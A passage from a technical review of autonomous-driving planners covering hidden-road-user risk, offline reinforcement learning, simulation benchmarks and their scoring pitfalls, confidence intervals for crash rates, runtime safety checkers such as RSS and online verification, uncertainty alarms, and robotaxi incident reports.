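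| Planner | Average minimum time to collision | Frames with under 3 s to collision |
|---|---|---|
| No account of hidden road users | 3.6 s | 16.3 |
| Trajectories predicted by *Scene Informer* | 4.3 s | 14.4 |
| Reachable sets of phantoms | 4.4 s | 10.6 |
| Risk map learned from logs alone | 4.9 s | 10.0 |
| Risk map learned with added vehicles | 7.7 s | 5.4 |

Training on the logs alone improved the network, but the added vehicles improved it more. The comparison does not measure delay, so some of the extra time to collision may come from slower driving. The risk values are also not probabilities, because the added vehicles start at random positions and then drive so as to create conflict. The map may show where danger is greatest, but it cannot provide the 0.2% probability needed to choose between fast and slow.

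Ma and colleagues tested whether added hazards can improve an existing planner. A search with full knowledge of the future found safe manoeuvres for their artificial encounters, and LatentDriver trained further on a half-and-half mix of these demonstrations and ordinary logs:

| Version of LatentDriver | Collisions with the inserted road user | Distance in 8 s without one |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 73% | 103 m |
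| Further training on logs | 78% | 71 m |
| Further training on logs and demonstrations | 24% | 58 m |

Further training on ordinary logs made the planner slower and cut its contacts with other road users from 17.5% to 0.4% of tests, but did not reduce collisions with the inserted road user. Adding the demonstrations cut those collisions by more than two thirds, but raised contacts with others to 4.6% and reduced progress further. Slower driving does not explain the whole effect. In tests where the planner trained with demonstrations went at least as far on an empty road as the one trained on logs alone, its collision rate was still 42%, compared with 77% for the other planner. However, the collision figures come from 484 tests in which the planner could avoid a collision by reacting after the road user appeared. They show that its reactions improved, but do not establish that it learned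 to slow down for someone it could not see.

*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) addresses this more directly, with a scripted expert that slows to 4 m/s before the front of the car reaches the obstruction. Every scene with a hidden pedestrian has a paired scene without one, and the expert approaches the obstruction the same way in both. A model trained on these pairs has to associate slowing with the obstruction, because the pedestrian doesn't affect the expert's driving until they emerge. At 4 m/s, with the delay and braking assumed earlier, the car can stop in 3.3 metres.

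Offline reinforcement learning can also use such examples if the dataset contains them. Asodia, Dagda and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking*, trained three algorithms on 22,101 steps recorded in CARLA at a crossing behind a parked van. Their reward stops paying for speed when a combined risk score passes a threshold. The score rises if a pedestrian is on the road, if vehicles hide part of the crossing, or if a pedestrian who was visible has just disappeared. With the view fully blocked, the results over 100 drives per setting were:

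| Algorithm | Few pedestrians: success / collision / timeout | Many pedestrians: success / collision / timeout |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit Q-learning | 96% / 1% / 3% | 91% / 3% / 6% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 61% / 0% / 39% | 42% / 0% / 58% |
| BPPO (improves a cloned policy in small steps) | 96% / 4% / 0% | 91% / 9% / 0% |

Conservative Q-learning had no collisions in these settings, but often failed to get past the crossing in time. Implicit Q-learning was nearly as safe and far more useful. All three algorithms had the same data and rewards, so the differences in driving, from assertive to frequently at a standstill, came from the choice of algorithm alone.

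Rewards of this kind are harder to compute for real recordings. The penalty for speed near a pedestrian depends on the pedestrian's distance, which Asodia and colleagues estimate from the pedestrian's height in the camera image. They can't make this estimate while the pedestrian is out of sight. On 1,315 real images from Audi's driving dataset, their method flagged only 29% of the scenes that a human annotator had marked as unsafe, though it detected one largely hidden pedestrian whom the annotator had missed.

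The probability that someone steps out is the hardest quantity to learn from logs. If nobody steps out in $n$ independent passes of similar vans, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance per pass is about $3/n$. In the worked example, a planner using CVaR at 5% drives fast only if the chance is below 0.021%, so a developer would need about 14,300 passes with nobody stepping out to justify that speed. Even then, the count includes only people who stepped out while the recording car was there. It misses a child who would have stepped out in front of a car that arrived a second later. To count her, the developer would need another viewpoint, such as a roadside camera or the log of a car coming the other way.

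## Testing a planner in simulation

A driving log doesn't show what would have happened if a new planner had been driving, so developers test planners in simulation before putting them on the road. Nearly every crash rate and driving score in the preceding sections comes from such a test. Interpreting these figures requires knowing how the simulated road users move and how the score combines crashes with progress.

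### Matching the human path and driving well

An open-loop test compares the planner's path with the one that a person drove in the same scene. A common measure is the average displacement error, the mean distance between the planned positions $\hat p_t$ and the recorded positions $p_t$:

$$\mathrm{ADE}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert\hat p_t-p_t\rVert$$

In an open-loop test, the car never carries out the plan, so errors cannot build up. In a closed-loop test, the simulator moves the car as planned, and the planner plans again from wherever the car ends up.

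Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, ran both kinds of test on nuPlan. The open-loop score reflects errors in position and heading over eight seconds, and the closed-loop scores come from 15-second simulations:

| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
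| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed (hand-written) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| IDM (hand-written) | 38 | 76 | 77 |

PDM-Open had the best open-loop score, although it received only the centre line of its route and its own recent motion and so could not detect other road users. In one scene, it chose the same lane as the human driver, but its small errors accumulated until it left the road. IDM chose a different lane, which gave it a poor open-loop score, but it drove safely. When Dauner and colleagues cut IDM's acceleration setting to a tenth of its original value, its open-loop score rose from 38 to 48, while its closed-loop score in traffic that reacted to it fell from 77 to 54.

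Later comparisons also found that a planner with low open-loop error does not reliably drive well in closed loop. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for seven planners on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA. UniAD had the smallest path error but the second-lowest driving score. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) found almost no correlation between displacement error and closed-loop score across 83 planners on nuPlan.

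### Traffic that repeats itself and traffic that gives way

Log replay can count a planner's caution as a fault. A car that waits where the recorded driver went ahead may be hit from behind by a vehicle that cannot brake, as happened to UMBRELLA-P. Pedestrians cause a similar problem, even in nuPlan's reactive tests. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) reports that these tests still replay pedestrians and cyclists because their behaviour is hard to model. Someone who crossed just behind the recorded car may walk into the planner's car if it arrives two seconds later.

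Reactive traffic avoids many of these crashes, but it can also rescue a reckless planner. Fu, Gulino and colleagues (2023), in *Waymax*, trained planners by reinforcement learning in replayed traffic and in traffic that follows its recorded path but uses IDM to brake for vehicles ahead. They then tested each planner in both:

| Traffic in training | Collisions in replayed traffic | Collisions in IDM traffic |
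|---|---|---|
| Replayed | 8.7% | 4.9% |
| IDM | 25.2% | 6.5% |

The two planners look similar in IDM traffic, but in replayed traffic the one trained with IDM crashes in 25.2% of scenes. Fu and colleagues suggest that it had little incentive to avoid collisions because the other cars would stop for it. Real drivers would have prevented some of these crashes, but the other planner crashed a third as often in the same replayed traffic.

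Waymax counts any overlap between two road users' outlines as a collision, whoever is at fault. Even the recorded human drives have collisions by this measure in about 0.6% of scenes, because the recorded outlines are slightly wrong. A planner's collision rate near that level may be mostly measurement noise.

IDM can also cause crashes. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) point out that nuPlan's IDM cars ignore vehicles in the neighbouring lane even where the two lanes are about to merge. They examined the 51 scenes of the Val14 test set in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. In 20 of them the simulation failed, for example by starting the car off the road, and in another eight the IDM cars drove unrealistically, for example through a red light. More than half of the low scores were therefore poor measures of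 the planner.

*nuPlan-R* replaces IDM with a diffusion model trained on real traffic. It controls the vehicles most likely to interact with the ego vehicle, while the rest repeat their recorded motion. On the hard test scenes, the change reverses the order of two planners:

| Driver of the ego vehicle | IDM traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (hand-written) | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 60.3 | 73.4 |
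| Recorded human path | 68.8 | 85.9 |

The rise in the last row suggests that IDM traffic had been hindering ordinary human driving. But learned traffic may favour planners that imitate people, since both learn from similar recordings. If a planner does well in only one kind of traffic, it may suit that traffic without being a better planner in general.

### What the benchmarks measure

NAVSIM tests planners that work from real camera images. In its first version, the planner plans once, and a simulator carries out the plan for four seconds while the other road users repeat their recorded motion. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore classes it as an open-loop test with simulation-based measures. *S2Planner* (2026) gives the score for each scene as

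$$\mathrm{PDMS}=\mathrm{NC}\times\mathrm{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\mathrm{EP}+5\,\mathrm{TTC}+2\,\mathrm{C}}{12}$$

NC falls to zero or a half if the car causes a collision, and DAC is zero if the car leaves the drivable area. EP measures progress, TTC measures whether the car kept a large enough time margin before a possible collision, and C measures comfort.

The second version adds a test of recovery. Cao and colleagues rendered images from positions up to two metres to either side of the human path, and at various distances along it. The planner plans from the real images in the first stage and from the rendered ones in the second. Second-stage results count more the closer the rendered position is to where the first plan ended. The final score is the first-stage score times the weighted average from the second stage, so a planner that does well only from the human's position scores poorly.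 These scores had a correlation of 0.89 with nuPlan's closed-loop scores, compared with 0.83 for a single stage. Cao and colleagues do not claim that the scores predict driving on real roads.

Bench2Drive has 220 short routes with 44 kinds of interaction. Its driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a factor for each violation, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. Its success rate is the share of routes completed without any violation.

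Scores on the easier benchmarks are close to the maximum. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CodeWAM*, report 93.6 on the first version of NAVSIM for a planner that simulates its own motion under each candidate plan. DrivoR, the planner in *Driving on Registers* (2026), reached 94.6 with extra simulated training data. The hard scenes of the second version, called navhard, leave far more room for improvement:

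| Benchmark | Test | Other vehicles | Recent scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan (Val14) | 15 seconds, closed loop | Replayed or IDM | CaRL, tuned to the benchmark: 93.9 and 93.1 |
| InterPlan | 80 rare scenes, closed loop | IDM, some of it assertive | ICDP: 62.7 |
| NAVSIM, first version | One four-second plan | Replayed | DrivoR: 94.6; CodeWAM: 93.6 |
| NAVSIM, navhard | Two four-second stages | IDM | PDM-Closed: 56.6; DrivoR: 54.5; CodeWAM: 50.6 |
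| Bench2Drive | 220 routes, closed loop | Simulated | SparseDriveV2: 89.2, with 70% success |

PDM-Closed receives the true positions of other road users, while DrivoR and CodeWAM work from cameras. Chen and colleagues also report a score of 92.1 using the second version's formula on ordinary scenes with a single stage, which leaves out the recovery test. Cao and colleagues discourage such unofficial versions of the benchmark because even subtle differences in set-up can change the scores.

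Wang and colleagues compared eight planners that had scores on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.90, where 1 means an identical order. With eight planners, the plausible range is roughly 0.5 to 0.98. SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight on NAVSIM but came fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute its lower rank to penalties for slow driving, but they also state that the protocol for these Bench2Drive results leaves such penalties out of the driving score. Two of the planners that beat SafeDrive on Bench2Drive had made less progress than SafeDrive on NAVSIM, so the cause of its lower rank is unclear.

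### Reading a score

A stationary car seldom hits anything, and *NAVSIM* (2024) excludes some collisions that happen while the ego vehicle is stationary. If a stationary car gets full marks for everything except progress, it scores $(0+5+2)/12$, or 58 out of 100. The same car scores zero on nuPlan, which multiplies the whole score by zero when a car fails to make progress.

Apart from such multipliers, nuPlan's score is a weighted average of time to collision (weight 5), progress (5), speed limits (4) and comfort (2). A planner that covers half the expected distance but is otherwise faultless scores $(5+2.5+4+2)/16$, or 84 out of 100, provided that it passes the minimum for progress. An otherwise faultless planner that covers the full distance but causes a serious crash in one scene out of ten scores 90, although someone who wants a cautious planner would choose the slower one.

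Bench2Drive has a similar ambiguity. A car that hits a pedestrian and then completes the route scores 50, and so does a car that drives half the route without any violation. The score also depends on whether the protocol penalizes slow driving. Wang and colleagues list Hydra-NeXt at 65.9 with the penalty and 73.9 without it.

Simulation tests should report crashes, progress and completed drives separately, because a planner can avoid crashes without completing its manoeuvre. In InterPlan's 30 lane-change scenes, Hallgarten and colleagues found that IDM and PDM-Closed never collided but also never reached the lane they needed. IDM with a lane-change rule reached it in 52% of scenes and avoided collisions in 80%. The trade-off was milder in the second stage of navhard, where the four learned planners with the best collision scores had progress scores of 64 to 78, while the other four that use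 cameras had 85 to 90.

### How far chance can explain the result

Suppose a planner crashes in 41 of 1,000 scenarios, as the CQL planner of Guillen-Perez did. Another 1,000 scenarios of the same kind would probably give a different number. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ independent scenarios, the Wilson method gives a 95% confidence interval of

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

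With $\hat p=0.041$ and $n=1{,}000$, the interval runs from 3.0% to 5.5%.

A planner with no crashes in 1,000 scenarios may still have a crash rate above zero. If its true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no crash in $n$ scenarios is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so $3/n$ is the approximate 95% upper limit on the crash rate (the "rule of three"). The limit is 0.3% for 1,000 scenarios and about 10% for the 30 lane changes that IDM completed without a crash.

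When two planners drive the same scenarios, only those where one crashed and the other did not help to tell them apart. Suppose that the old planner crashed 41 times and the new one 30 times:

| Only the old planner crashed | Only the new planner crashed | Chance of so uneven a split if both are equally safe |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14 | 11% |
| 12 | 1 | 0.3% |

Both rows show 11 fewer crashes, but only the second is strong evidence. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper gives only the two totals.

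These calculations assume that the scenarios are independent. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) presents InterPlan-LongTail, a set of 80 rare scenes built by applying eight templates to ten base scenes. A planner that misreads one base scene may fail in all eight of its versions, so the true uncertainty is larger than it would be for 80 independent scenes. The intervals also don't account for differences between training runs or any mismatch between the simulator and real traffic.

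It is tempting to compare such rates with human crashes per mile. If the 1,000 scenarios last nine seconds each at an average of 10 m/s, they cover 90 kilometres, and 41 crashes amount to one every 2.2 kilometres. The US average cited with the Gigaflow results is one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres. But the two figures measure different things:

- Developers often select scenarios for their interactions, whereas most human miles are uneventful.
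- A simulated crash can be a slight overlap of two outlines or a rear-end collision with a replayed car, neither of which would appear in police records.
- The simulated planner often receives the exact positions of other road users.
- Test data can leave out difficult conditions. The nuPlan recordings, for example, exclude night and heavy rain.

Even a crash-free result would not settle the comparison, because by the rule of three a planner would have to drive about 2.5 million representative kilometres without a crash to show that its rate is no worse than one per 829,000 kilometres.

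### Settings chosen in the test simulator

Many offline methods have settings, such as the strength of pessimism, that determine whether the car creeps, waits or rushes. If a developer trains twenty versions offline, drives each in the simulator and keeps the best, the choice of planner is not offline, because it uses simulator feedback that the logs did not contain.

Picking the version with the lowest crash rate in testing also makes the planner look safer than it is. Suppose that twenty versions all have a true crash rate of 5%, and the developer tests each on a separate set of 1,000 scenarios. The lowest measured rate will be about 3.7% on average, roughly a quarter below the true rate. If the developer tested that version again on new scenarios, its measured rate would be about 5%.

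Selim and colleagues chose ICDP's penalty weights by its average score on Test14-Hard and Test14-Random, two of the three nuPlan test sets on which they report results. ICDP leads the best earlier planner by 1.9 to 3.4 points on those two sets, but by only about 1 point on Val14. The sets differ in other ways, so the choice of weights may not explain the gap, but the Val14 result is better evidence because that set was not used to choose them.

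It is better to choose settings on separate recordings and use the test set only once. NAVSIM's first version has no standard validation set, so *S2Planner* recommends building one from the training data, putting each driving log entirely in either the training or the validation set, and publishing the list of scenes. Chen and colleagues used held-out data to set how much better than CodeWAM's default a candidate plan must be before the planner switches to it.

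Some planners also have the benchmark's scoring formula, or a similar one, built in. CodeWAM combines its predictions in the same way as the NAVSIM score, and PDM-Closed ranks its proposals with a function much like nuPlan's. Such a planner may drive well, but its score partly reflects that it maximises what the benchmark measures.

### Estimating performance from the logs alone

Off-policy evaluation avoids the simulator by estimating a new policy's return from recorded drives. The simplest method, importance sampling, gives more weight to drives that the new policy would have been likely to produce:

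$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,G^i,\qquad w_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)}{\pi_\beta(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)}$$

Here $G^i$ is the return of recorded drive $i$, $\pi$ is the new policy and $\pi_\beta$ is the policy of the recorded drivers. Suppose that 10% of drivers brake for a parked van and the new policy brakes 90% of the time. Each drive with braking then has a weight of 9, and each drive without it has a weight of 1/9. A few drives dominate the average, and the effective number of drives is

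$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For 1,000 recorded drives, this is about 123, or about 2 if each drive contains three such decisions. Importance sampling therefore works best for short stretches of driving and for policies close to the recorded one.

Rare crashes are a harder problem. If no recorded drive ended in a crash, the sum includes only returns from safe drives, so the estimate contains no crashes whatever the new policy does. The sum also omits actions that no driver took. The method also requires the probability of each recorded action. An automated planner can store that probability, but for human drivers a developer must estimate it, and a cue missing from the log, such as eye contact, will bias the result.

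Another approach is to train a value network for the new policy on the logs. This makes better use of long drives, but the network must extrapolate to actions that don't appear in the logs, as in Q-learning. Off-policy evaluation can help discard weak planners before simulation, but a good estimate from crash-free logs is not evidence that a planner avoids crashes.

### Tests for shifted, rare and hidden dangers

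Ordinary scenes rarely include the situations in which caution matters most. NAVSIM's second stage tests planners from shifted positions using rendered images, and Cao and colleagues checked whether the rendering itself lowered scores. An imitation planner scored 62.3 on real images, 61.0 on rendered images from the same positions and 44.2 on rendered images from shifted positions, so almost all of the drop came from the shift. For longer drives, simulators such as HUGSIM and AlpaSim render new images as the car moves.

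InterPlan tests planners on rare events by adding construction sites, crashed vehicles and jaywalking pedestrians to nuPlan scenes. PDM-Closed scored 42 on it, compared with 92 on Val14. The pedestrians start to cross as the ego vehicle approaches, at places such as bus stops where a driver could expect them, so the planner always has a chance to react. PDM-Closed still scored only 48 in the pedestrian scenes, while plain IDM scored 66. PDM-Closed checks its possible speeds only two seconds ahead, and in two scenes a crash was unavoidable by the time the pedestrian came within that range. In another, it avoided a collision by swerving around the pedestrians at high speed instead of stopping, which would pass as a success if only crashes were counted.

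The most informative tests for hidden road users compare paired runs of the same scene. Ma and colleagues ran each scene with the view blocked and then clear, which separates a failure to see from a failure to react. A second pair of runs, with and without a hidden person, shows whether the car slows down before anyone appears. The planner's observations are the same in both runs until the person appears, so its speed on reaching the gap directly measures its caution.

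### Judging a claim that a planner is safer

1. Check that the planner drove in closed loop, and disregard results that only measure distance from a human path.
2. Look for results in both replayed and reacting traffic, and find out which kind of traffic the planner trained in.
3. Put crashes, distance covered and completed drives side by side. If the safer planner is also slower, compare it with the old planner limited to the same average speed.
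4. Work out the confidence interval, count the scenarios in which only one of the two planners crashed, and look for results from several training runs.
5. Find out which scenes the developers used to choose the settings, and rely on results from other scenes.
6. Look for separate results on shifted, rare and blocked-view scenes, and watch some of the failures.
7. Restate the claim with its conditions. "Safer than a human driver" may turn out to mean "fewer collisions than another planner in 1,000 nine-second scenes with replayed traffic".

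## Checking and limiting the planner on the road

A planner that does well in simulation can still propose a dangerous plan on the road, because tests cover only some of the situations it will meet. Developers therefore add safeguards that act while the car drives. A checker can reject an unsafe plan, a fallback manoeuvre can stop the car, and an uncertainty alarm can slow it or call for human help. All of these safeguards depend on assumptions, and there are several public examples of what happened when one failed in Waymo's robotaxis.

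### A safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of explicit rules from the driving-technology company Mobileye. A checker can apply them to the output of any planner, learned or not. The best-known rule requires a car to keep enough distance to stop in time if the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can:

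$$d_{\min}=\max\left\{0,\;v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right\}$$

Here $v_r$ is the speed of the ego vehicle and $v_f$ is that of the vehicle ahead. The formula assumes that the ego vehicle accelerates at its maximum rate $a$ throughout its response time $\rho$, then brakes at a rate of at least $b_r$. It also assumes that the vehicle ahead brakes at no more than $b_f$.

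Suppose that both vehicles travel at 10 m/s, with $\rho=0.5$ seconds, $a=2$, $b_r=6$ and $b_f=8$ m/s². The four terms are 5, 0.25, 10.08 and 6.25 metres, which gives a safe distance of 9.1 metres. Changing one value at a time gives:

| Change | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 9.1 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 16.8 m |
| Ego vehicle can brake at only 3 m/s² | 19.2 m |
| Vehicle ahead can brake at 10 m/s² | 10.3 m |
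| Vehicle ahead is stationary | 15.3 m |

If the gap falls below the safe distance, RSS requires the car to make a "proper response". *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind the rules, describes this as braking at the maximum comfortable rate after a delay of no more than $\rho$. The planner may do anything during the delay, so the safe-distance formula accounts for full acceleration.

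The guarantee holds only if the checker's assumed values are right. Suppose the checker assumes braking of 6 m/s², but worn tyres on a wet road provide only 3 m/s². In the worst case, a car following at 9.1 metres would then hit the stopped vehicle at 7.8 m/s. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) lists many reasons why braking may be weaker than expected, including hot brakes, slopes and bends. The vehicle ahead may also have better brakes than the checker assumes.

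They also found that the formula misses some collisions. It compares where the two vehicles come to rest, but they can collide before then if the ego vehicle is faster and has better brakes. Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 12 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the vehicle ahead travels at 10 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². If the ego vehicle takes 0.5 seconds to respond and does not accelerate in that time, the formula gives a safe distance of 2.5 metres. But the ego vehicle would gain 3.5 metres on the other before their speeds matched, so vehicles that started 2.5 metres apart would collide. Koopman and colleagues add a second condition to cover such cases.

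Assuming the worst value for every condition would make the car impractical, because a distance that is safe on an icy hill is far too long for a dry, flat road. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into small regions, each with its own limits, and proving safety within each one. The remaining risk is that the car selects the wrong region, for example by treating an icy road as a wet one.

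Even with correct values, RSS is meant to keep a car from causing accidents, not to keep it out of all of them, as *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022) explains. A car that keeps its distance can still be hit from behind. However, Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* says a car should swerve into the next lane to avoid a sudden obstacle if this would not cause another crash.

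### Keeping a proven stop available

RSS applies a formula to each situation. Online verification instead computes everywhere that other road users could go and checks the car's plan against all of it. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, place this check between the planner and the controller. In every planning cycle, it works as follows:

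1. It computes the reachable set of each detected road user, allowing for measurement errors, and from it the area that the road user could occupy at each moment.
2. It takes the first part of the planner's trajectory and attaches a fail-safe trajectory, such as braking to a stop or moving to the hard shoulder.
3. It computes the area that the ego vehicle could occupy along this combined path, including steering and braking errors.
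4. If the two areas never overlap, the car may follow the new plan. Otherwise, it carries out the fail-safe trajectory from the previous cycle.

The car starts with a proven fallback and switches to a new plan only if that plan also has one. Suppose the car is driving at 10 m/s and the planner proposes to keep that speed. The checker tests half a second of driving at that speed followed by braking at 6 m/s², which takes 13.3 metres in total. If a cyclist could reach that stretch in time to be hit, the checker rejects the plan. The car then brakes using the previous plan's fallback, over a stretch that the checker has already shown to be clear.

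Checking only a short part of the planner's trajectory keeps the car from stopping too often. The areas that other road users could reach grow quickly with time and may soon cover the whole road. Many plans look unsafe over their full length until new measurements, a moment later, rule out some of the possible movements.

*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) tested the approach on critical urban scenes recorded in real traffic. The car carried out only safe trajectories, even when its planner ignored other road users. This is encouraging for learned planners, because the proof does not depend on how the planner works. However, a bad planner would trigger the fallback often, so a safe result with a checker does not mean that the planner drives well.

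The guarantee covers what Pek and colleagues call legal safety, meaning the car never causes an accident as long as others obey traffic rules. The earlier framework assumes that vehicles do not reverse, accelerate beyond a set speed, or move into a lane for oncoming traffic. If a road user violates one of these assumptions, the checker drops it for that road user, but only after observing the violation. By then, the stored fallback may no longer be safe.

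The physical limits the checker assumes matter just as much. In their examples, Pek, Koschi and Althoff assumed that pedestrians accelerate at no more than 0.6 m/s². At that rate, a pedestrian starting from a standstill covers 1.2 metres in two seconds. A child who accelerates at 2 m/s² covers 4 metres in the same time and could end up in front of the car, in an area the checker had treated as empty. A higher limit would protect her but make the car slow down for everyone standing near the kerb.

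The framework takes detected obstacles as its input, so a developer must also add phantom obstacles to represent road users who may be in places the sensors cannot see. Pek also notes that many existing methods are too slow for planners that replan 20 times a second, cannot guarantee safety over unlimited time, or offer no alternative when they reject a plan.

### Calibrating an uncertainty alarm

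Safety proofs cover only the dangers that someone has modelled. An uncertainty alarm, such as the disagreement measure in Robust Imitative Planning, can slow the car in unfamiliar situations that the proofs don't cover. But a disagreement score of 2 or 20 has no meaning by itself, so a developer needs to know how often danger follows each score to set a threshold.

An alarm is calibrated if its estimates match these frequencies, so that danger arises in about 1% of the moments to which it assigns a 1% probability. Let $p$ be that probability, $C$ the harm from missing a danger and $c$ the cost of a needless slowdown. If slowing prevents the harm, it is worthwhile when

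$$pC>(1-p)c\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p>\frac{c}{c+C}$$

If missing a danger is 600 times as bad as slowing needlessly, the car should slow whenever the probability of danger is above 0.17%. An uncalibrated alarm that reports 0.1% when the true probability is 1% would let the car continue at full speed.

The balance is difficult because danger is rare. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 approaches to parked vans are dangerous, and a developer can choose between three thresholds:

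| Threshold | Dangers detected | Dangers missed | Needless slowdowns | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 5 | 9,990 | 0.9% |
| Middle | 80 | 20 | 999 | 7% |
| High | 50 | 50 | 100 | 33% |

Moving from the high threshold to the middle one adds 899 slowdowns and detects 30 more dangers, or about 30 slowdowns for each extra danger detected. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one adds about 600 slowdowns for each one. The low threshold is therefore the right choice if missing a danger is more than 600 times as bad as slowing needlessly. Slowing by a few metres per second may well do little enough harm to meet this condition. Stopping in fast traffic is too dangerous to meet it, because another vehicle may hit the car from behind, so it makes sense to slow at a low threshold and stop only at a higher one.

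An alarm calibrated in one place may be miscalibrated in another. If danger is ten times as common near schools, 45% of alarms at the middle threshold are real there, compared with 7% elsewhere. A developer who calibrated the alarm on ordinary streets would underestimate the risk near a school. The alarm also needs rechecking after every software update, because retraining can change how much the networks disagree.

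That check requires dangerous examples, which logs seldom contain. Even if there were 100 of them and the planner's monitor detected 80, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate would be 71% to 87%. Staged examples help, but they may be easier to detect than real dangers. No threshold can detect a mistake that all the networks share.

### Calling a person, or staying off the road

Some alarms trigger a request for remote help. This suits a car that has already stopped, but a person cannot respond in time to prevent most collisions. According to NTSB investigators, the remote agent in the Santa Monica crash became involved after the impact, calling the emergency services and later directing the car to the kerb.

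Frequent needless requests could also make the agents' answers less reliable. Suppose 3,000 cars each pass 50 parked vans a day and send every alarm raised at the middle threshold to an agent. The agents would receive about 1,600 requests a day, and an agent who always answered "go ahead" would be right 93% of the time.

Agents can give wrong answers, as one did in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a driverless Waymo car stopped for a school bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms. The car's system sent an agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there were no crashes.

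In this case, the car first responded cautiously, and the human answer overrode that response. A stricter rule would keep the car stopped until the agent and the car's perception both indicated that the signals were off. This would reduce mistakes, but by less if both relied on the same unclear images.

Operators can also restrict where and when the cars drive. After Waymo cars drove into flooded roads, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim remedy, according to NHTSA (2026). The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reports that an earlier software patch had failed to solve the problem. Such restrictions do not depend on the planner recognising a danger, but someone must first identify the dangerous conditions.

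### What operators disclose about their planners

These incident reports reveal little about how the planners work. Waymo says that its system predicts the intentions of other road users and has features to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles, but it does not say in its school-bus recall report which of these parts are learned. Baniodeh and colleagues trained imitation planners on Waymo's driving data, but their research paper does not describe the released software, so similar networks may or may not drive the robotaxis.

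Nuro has published more about its design, but the planner that Booher and colleagues ran on the company's fleet did its reinforcement learning in simulation, not offline from logs. Mobileye's checker, RSS, is also public, and Koopman and colleagues reported in 2019 that the company's automated test fleet was using it. We can't tell from this how the planner behind the checker was trained.

NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast near schools. The petitioner supplied three links to video footage, and NHTSA has not yet decided whether to investigate. The footage may be evidence of how the cars behave, but viewers cannot tell from it how the system was trained or which part of it is at fault.

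None of these accounts describes a planner trained by offline reinforcement learning in service on public roads. The closest example is ICDP, which Selim and colleagues ran on a truck on a closed test track. An operator could use such methods without saying so, but an operator's good safety record is evidence for the methods only if the operator says it uses them.

### Comparing driverless and human crash rates

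Waymo argues that its cars are much safer than human drivers. In a statement quoted in Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that they have "twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians". That would be a reduction of about 92%. The statement gives neither the mileage nor the number of crashes, which determine how much the figure means:

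| Crashes expected from human drivers | Crashes by driverless cars | Ratio | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 2 to 470 |
| 60 | 5 | 12 | 5 to 37 |

These counts are invented, and the intervals don't include any uncertainty in the human rate. In both rows the driverless cars are safer, but how much safer is uncertain.

Waymo's cars had reportedly driven 170 million miles (274 million kilometres) without a driver by mid-2026, according to Curry's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. At the US average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres, human drivers would have had about 330 crashes over that distance. This is enough to compare rates of common crashes, but not of deaths. Pek, Koschi and Althoff cite an estimate that a self-driving car needs 440 million kilometres of testing to show that it outperforms humans, and add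 that every major software change requires new testing. By the rule of three, 440 million kilometres without an event would show a rate below one per 147 million kilometres, which is roughly the rate of road deaths.

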